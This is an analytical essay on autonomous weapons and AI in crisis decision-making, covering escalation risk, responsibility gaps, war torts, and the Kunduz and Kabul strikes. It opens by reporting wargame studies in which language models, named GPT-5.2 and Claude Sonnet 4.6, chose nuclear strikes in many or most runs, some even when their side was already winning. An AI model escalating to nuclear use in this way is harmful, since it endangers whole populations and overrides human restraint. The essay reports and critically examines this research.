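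*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the opposite conditions, with models advising a fictional state whose leaders expected to win and which could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Five of the nine models launched a nuclear strike in most runs, even when the state was already certain to win. The language of the instructions also affected some models' decisions. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with English instructions and 17 percent with Japanese instructions.

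GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice recommendation | Less than 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17 percent of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | All games |
| Touchent | One decision, told to win, no retaliation possible | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

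No single figure describes how likely a model is to escalate. An armed force would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its real instructions and against varied opponents. Even then, the system might answer the same question differently each time. Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions.

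### What simulated play can show about real command

None of the experiments with language models tested speed. The models took turns, and nobody tried to intervene between them. These studies are evidence about how readily a model responds with force (r), but not about whether people could stop the exchange. RAND's game does address speed, but it is a single game.

Payne writes that nobody has proposed letting a language model command nuclear forces. The results matter more for models that advise leaders. A leader who asks a model for options in a crisis might receive a nuclear threat among them, and automation bias could make it harder to reject. But the experiments had no leader who could question the advice, so they do not show how often it would change a decision.

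Models may also repeat patterns from their training text. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a nuclear crisis might similarly reproduce Cold War writing about escalation. Running the model more times would not reveal this bias, because every copy shares it.

People do not behave in games exactly as they would in a war either. League and Dawson note that human players have a strong bias towards action, and everyone in a game knows that no one will die. Simulations are most useful for finding dangerous behaviour before an army relies on a system. A model that launches nuclear weapons because its instructions contain a deadline should not be used. Restraint in games is weaker evidence about how a model would behave in war, as is success on a test range, because the conditions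 may differ.

### Reasons machines might calm a crisis

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that machines do not panic or fear for their lives. If the Vincennes had carried no crew, its commanders ashore could have accepted the risk of waiting for better information about the airliner.

Governments may also find it easier to accept the loss of a machine. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he might have decided differently. The case supports using uncrewed vehicles but also leaving retaliation to people, because an automatic response would have struck before anyone weighed those deaths.

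A similar argument applies to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear that a first strike will destroy their ability to respond may launch as soon as they receive a warning. If they know that some of their weapons will survive, they can wait. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear risk describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear drone meant to cross the ocean underwater at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, presumably after an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin. At that speed it would take about three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, so a weapon can be autonomous without acting quickly.

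This would calm a crisis only if the drone stayed in port until an attack had actually happened. Communication underwater is difficult, so the owner might be unable to recall a drone launched because of a false alarm.

Machines' lack of fear may also remove a source of restraint. Payne suggests that the models lacked the fear of nuclear war that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Johnson similarly argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines: Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (2020) that AI advice would destabilise crises by replacing human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Neither argument shows that people are reliably cautious.

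People have started every war so far, often after months of deliberation, so slow decisions do not guarantee peace. Governments that use autonomous weapons can still choose to invade their neighbours, and they also have to prevent wars that fast machine decisions could start without any government intending it.

### Safeguards between states

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. If states keep these promises, a chain of automatic reactions cannot lead to nuclear war without a human decision. But the promises do not prevent a conventional battle from escalating until leaders feel they have to make that decision.

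Incident agreements are meant to prevent accidents and to keep those that happen from escalating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. The rules prohibited simulated attacks on each other's ships and required crews to signal certain manoeuvres, and naval officers from both sides met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement could, for instance, set minimum distances between robot boats and give each navy a direct line for reporting malfunctions.

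Such an agreement would work best in peacetime encounters, when both governments want to avoid a fight. One side would need time to report that a shot was accidental, and the other would need time to believe it, so the message would help only if the boats were programmed to wait for it. In Payne's games, the side that suffered an accident sometimes tried to exploit it, and real governments might also lie about which shots were accidental.

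States could lower r directly by agreeing that no weapon may strike back at another country's forces without a person's approval. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot establish what a boat's software will do as easily as they can count missiles, and the boat's owner could change the software after they left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

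A navy can adopt some limits without inspections or an agreement with the enemy. For example, it can let a boat shoot down an incoming missile automatically but require an officer's approval before the boat fires at whoever launched it. The boat can then defend itself at machine speed without doing damage that would draw another response. Some missiles will still get through, and the boat has no comparable defence against ordinary gunfire, but requiring approval gives officers time to find out whether the first shot was an accident.

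## Who answers for a wrongful attack

Some critics think machine decisions in war would be worse than human ones even if both went wrong equally often, because a machine's errors leave an accountability gap. For example, if an officer approves a robot boat's shot and the boat sinks a ferry, the victims' families know whose decision to question, but if the boat fired by itself, they may learn that everyone involved did their job properly.

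### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known version of this objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that an army fights justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives never learn who decided to kill and why. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths normal.

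In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

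Armies usually propose to blame the commander, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a machine really chooses its own, the less control the commander has over the result. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for it.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that something can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer as people do, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his argument and holds that future military robots could deserve blame, but no existing weapon comes close to qualifying.

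Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that have something like goals of their own and revise them. He says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that can go astray. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck has no such goals, and its commander accepted the risk of that mistake by launching it.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, responsible for killings by the children his army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, whatever that person then decides to do.

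In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman similarly argues that commanders share the blame when they use a soldier or weapon they have reason to distrust. During the Iraq war, an American soldier named Steven Green helped rape and murder a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames both Green and the leaders who kept him on duty.

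These replies work when there were warning signs, but they don't settle who is responsible when a machine passed demanding tests, worked properly for a year and then bombed surrendering soldiers.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A similar gap arises in law, even without assuming that machines have goals. Rebecca Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that a person commits a war crime only by acting willfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. A person acts recklessly if they know that a bad result is possible and go ahead anyway. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that recklessness is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

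Responsibility would still be clear in some cases. A programmer who designed a drone to kill civilians would be guilty, and so would a commander who released a weapon in a city knowing it could not tell soldiers from civilians. The responsibility gap appears when nobody intended the attack or knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

Command responsibility does not fill the accountability gap. Under this doctrine, commanders are guilty if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that a robot cannot have the state of mind a crime requires, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent.

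A commander who ignores a warning can still be reckless. Identical drones share their flaws, so a commander who learns that one has attacked a bus has good reason to ground the others. Heller writes that an operator who kept using a weapon after it had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. But if a thousand drones make the same mistake in one afternoon, the commander has had no warning, and so cannot be called reckless for ignoring one.

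Legislators could make negligence a war crime. Crootof opposes this because fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal, and prosecutors would seem to choose defendants for political reasons. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects the law to move partly in that direction by punishing people who fail to supervise a weapon or who accept foreseeable risks. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

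### The gap that soldiers leave

Heller replies that honest human mistakes leave the same gap. A soldier who sincerely mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the error was grossly negligent. He therefore thinks the accountability objection succeeds only if machines would cause more of these unpunishable deaths than soldiers do.

If machines and soldiers made wrongful attacks at the same rate, the machines would probably leave more of them unpunished. Imagine that soldiers wrongly attack 100 vehicles in a year, 90 by honest mistake and ten out of anger. Courts can punish the soldiers who attacked out of anger. If drones also attack 100 vehicles, all by mistake, courts can punish nobody. But ten of the soldiers' attacks were murders, and being able to prosecute murders is a strange reason to prefer the soldiers who commit them. If the drones made only 80 mistakes,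 they would kill fewer people than the soldiers and leave fewer attacks unpunished.

The size of the responsibility gap is a poor measure of which force is worse. The gap matters more if punishing people prevents later attacks, or if victims' relatives have a right to an answer even when fewer people die. Sparrow believes relatives have that right.

Bo accepts that the human gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties felt pressure to keep the number low, while the commander trusted the estimate and the intelligence. AI adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training images and those who test the software, so everyone in it has more people to blame.

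### Bridges, medicines and enemy civilians

Simpson and Müller propose to treat a wrongful attack by a machine as an engineering failure. Their model is a bridge, for which society decides in advance how much reliability to demand:

| | Bridge | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Sets the loads and weather the bridge must withstand, and inspects it | Sets how reliably the weapon must spare civilians, and tests it |
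| Maker | Builds to that standard | Builds to that standard |
| User | Keeps a seven-ton truck off a bridge rated for five tons | Uses the weapon only in the approved conditions |
| Nobody to blame | A flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge | The weapon kills a civilian although everyone met their obligations |

A single failure is often not enough to show whether anyone was at fault. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug is worse than expected. They have to count cases across everyone who took it. Likewise, an army might approve a weapon expected to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. One dead civilian would not show that the weapon was defective, but a rate of ten for every 100 combatants would.

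Unlike people who choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, enemy civilians never agreed to the weapon's failure rate, and the weapon protects the soldiers attacking their country. Simpson and Müller answer that the weapon's risk to those civilians should be compared with the risk they would face from human soldiers. They give the example of villagers living below a new dam, who have reason to accept the chance that it will burst if it prevents more drownings than it is likely to cause. They conclude that an army may use autonomous weapons if they endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human force would, and if the remaining risk is as low as technology allows.

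This test is demanding because it concerns each civilian's total risk rather than the error rate per decision. Drones that make mistakes in a smaller share of decisions than soldiers do can still fail it if they make many more decisions. An army would also need to know how much risk its soldiers pose to civilians, which no army has measured well.

Some people can also be worse off even when the average risk falls. In a hypothetical district, each of 100,000 civilians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly killed by soldiers, so about 100 die. Using drones instead lowers the risk to 1 in 5,000 for 99,000 of the civilians. The other 1,000 ride buses that the software mistakes for army trucks, and their risk rises to 1 in 50. About 40 people die instead of 100, but the bus passengers are in 20 times as much danger as before.

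Simpson and Müller reject bargains of this kind. They require precautions that can be justified to each person at risk, and give an example of a policy that saves lives overall but is unfair because it puts a minority in more danger. They could reply that until someone discovers the flaw, any civilian might be in the unlucky group. That reply no longer works once the army knows about the buses, and the army then has to correct the software or stop using the drones there.

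Enforcement is the harder problem. People who live near a bad bridge can sue the builder or vote out the officials who approved it. Enemy civilians can't vote in the attacking country and rarely have access to its courts, and the government that sets the tolerated failure rate also wants to win the war. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold governments to account, but their argument doesn't give those organisations the power to do so. It shows that a tolerated failure rate could be fair to enemy civilians, but an attacking government has little reason to choose a fair one.

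### Making the state pay

Crootof proposes a category of "war torts", under which a state would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody was careless. Criminal law punishes wrongdoing, but tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, can require compensation from someone who did nothing blameworthy.

Many countries already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. It would spare victims from having to prove negligence by finding a careless decision somewhere in the weapon's design, testing or use. It would also give the state a reason to consider how often it uses the weapon, since it would sometimes have to pay compensation even when it had used the weapon carefully. A government that had to pay for attacks caused by hackers would have more reason to secure its software.

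According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), states are already responsible in principle for what their forces do, and the United Nations talks on these weapons have reaffirmed this. But it is difficult to make them pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved accept its authority. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it for disputes in general, and China, Russia and the United States were not among them. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims, but states would have to agree to create it.

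She is more hopeful that states will pay if payment does not imply guilt. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But these payments were voluntary or negotiated, so they are weak evidence that states would accept a binding duty to pay.

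Her 2016 proposal also leaves out harm that breaks no law, such as the deaths of bystanders in a lawful attack. In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) observes that nobody is liable for such deaths, whatever weapon caused them. Applying strict liability only to autonomous weapons would also give armies a reason to keep a nominal human operator to avoid paying.

### What logs can establish

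Machines may at least make attacks easier to investigate. Heller doubts that anyone could use an autonomous weapon to commit a deliberate war crime without leaving a trace of the order or the programming. A log can also preserve the image the machine recorded, so investigators would depend less on soldiers, who can lie about what they saw or misremember it.

Crootof and *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) both object that investigators may be unable to work out why a complex system acted as it did. A neural network's designers may not know why it labelled a bus an army truck, even with a complete record of its calculations.

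Both points can be true, because investigators often need only the simpler facts. A log can show that a commander launched a drone outside its approved area or that a supplier installed an untested version of the software. Either fact is enough to assign blame under Simpson and Müller's scheme. Thousands of logs together could also show whether a weapon exceeds its permitted failure rate. But the attacking army owns the logs, and victims gain little from them unless a court or an independent inspector can demand to see them.

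### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American air strikes in Afghanistan show how much accountability has followed human decisions to attack. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew did not have the list on board.

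The U.S. military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. It concluded that they had not committed a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. It paid about $6,000 for each person killed. Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments out of proportion to the harm and asked for an independent inquiry.

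On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed an aid worker's car for hours and believed he was preparing a bomb attack. An Air Force review found that a child was visible on video about two minutes before the launch. It blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. The Pentagon offered the family compensation and did not punish anyone.

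In both cases people chose the target, and investigators could identify them. This supports Heller's claim that honest mistakes already go unpunished, though two well-known cases cannot show how often this happens. Nearly nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Courts have done more about deliberate crimes. For example, an American court sentenced Steven Green to life in prison.

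Armies also have options short of a criminal trial. After Kunduz, the military could reprimand people for failing to follow procedures without proving that they meant to hit a hospital. It could also reprimand an officer who approved a drone after inadequate tests. The accountability gap for machines is therefore widest in criminal law and could be much narrower in military discipline, if armies use it.

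### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes the wrong person answers for a machine's failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the organisation that chose it. Bo cites Elish's finding that investigators and the public continued to hold pilots responsible as automation took over more of the flying.

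The crash of Air France Flight 447 is one of Elish's examples. As Crootof retells it, the stall alarm stopped when the stall became too extreme for the system to register. When the pilot did the right thing and the stall eased, the alarm sounded again, as if he had made a mistake. Calling the crash pilot error is accurate but leaves out the misleading alarm.

An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer after the second shootdown of 2003. He was in a similar position, because he had not chosen the automatic mode or decided how the crews were trained.

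An army could formally close the accountability gap by naming a supervisor for every group of drones. But if that supervisor has 20 seconds per target and sees only what the software displays, the army can punish them for a wrongful attack without having given them control over it. Punishing the supervisor also does little to prevent another error, because a replacement will have the same information and the same amount of time. The officers who decide how many targets each supervisor must review have more power to prevent such errors.

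### Human dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit the wrong target and a named officer answered for every death. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes the view that it matters how someone is killed, including how the decision was made. On this view, a person should consider whether to take a life, and leaving that decision to a calculation denies the victim's dignity, even if the victim is an enemy soldier.

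The usual reply is that killing with accepted weapons is no more respectful than killing with autonomous ones. Heller argues that neither a bomber crew at 25,000 feet nor an artillery crew firing at coordinates sees its victims as individuals. Someone hit by a missile can't tell whether a person or a program selected the target. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, likewise calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

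Given this reply, critics need to explain why they accept artillery. They could answer that they should never have accepted it, or that a gunner's commander at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. The second answer distinguishes artillery from a drone that searches for hours, but also from a landmine, which is not intelligent.

Simpson and Müller expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar, just as people's reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. Sparrow (2016) concedes in *Robots and respect* that his own objection depends largely on convention. But even if people do get used to the robots, that would not show that using them in war is right.

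Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who holds that a machine must never take a human life. He can only point out that more civilians, who also have dignity, may die under that rule if the machines really are more accurate. Sparrow grants that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would be a strong argument for using them.

The strength of the objection also depends on the target. The ICRC considers it most serious for weapons designed to attack people. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, so someone who takes it seriously could support banning only weapons that target people.

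### What a wrongful attack costs the army

Accountability also affects how many wrongful attacks happen. An army might have to choose between a drone with one channel for $10,000 and one with three independent channels for $30,000. If each examines 100 harmless vehicles, at the error rates used earlier, the cheaper drone will make one wrongful attack on average and the better drone about 0.03. If the army pays nothing for wrongful attacks, it saves $20,000 by buying the cheaper drone.

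If the army paid $6,000 per wrongful attack, the amount paid for one death at Kunduz, the expected cost of the cheap drone would rise to $16,000 and that of the better one to about $30,200. The army would still save money by buying the cheap drone. The better drone would become cheaper only if each wrongful attack cost the army more than about $20,600. At $1 million per attack, the cheap drone would cost more than $1 million and the better one about $60,000.

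Career penalties, like financial ones, can create this pressure. Officers who expect to lose their command after a preventable attack have a reason to insist on tests and to ground a faulty fleet. Simpson and Müller think some deaths can be blameless, but they accept that making someone legally liable for every failure could save many lives. If decision-makers lose nothing when a drone hits a bus, an army pushed to buy more drones can leave out the second sensor, skip the retest after an update and raise the cap on attacks.
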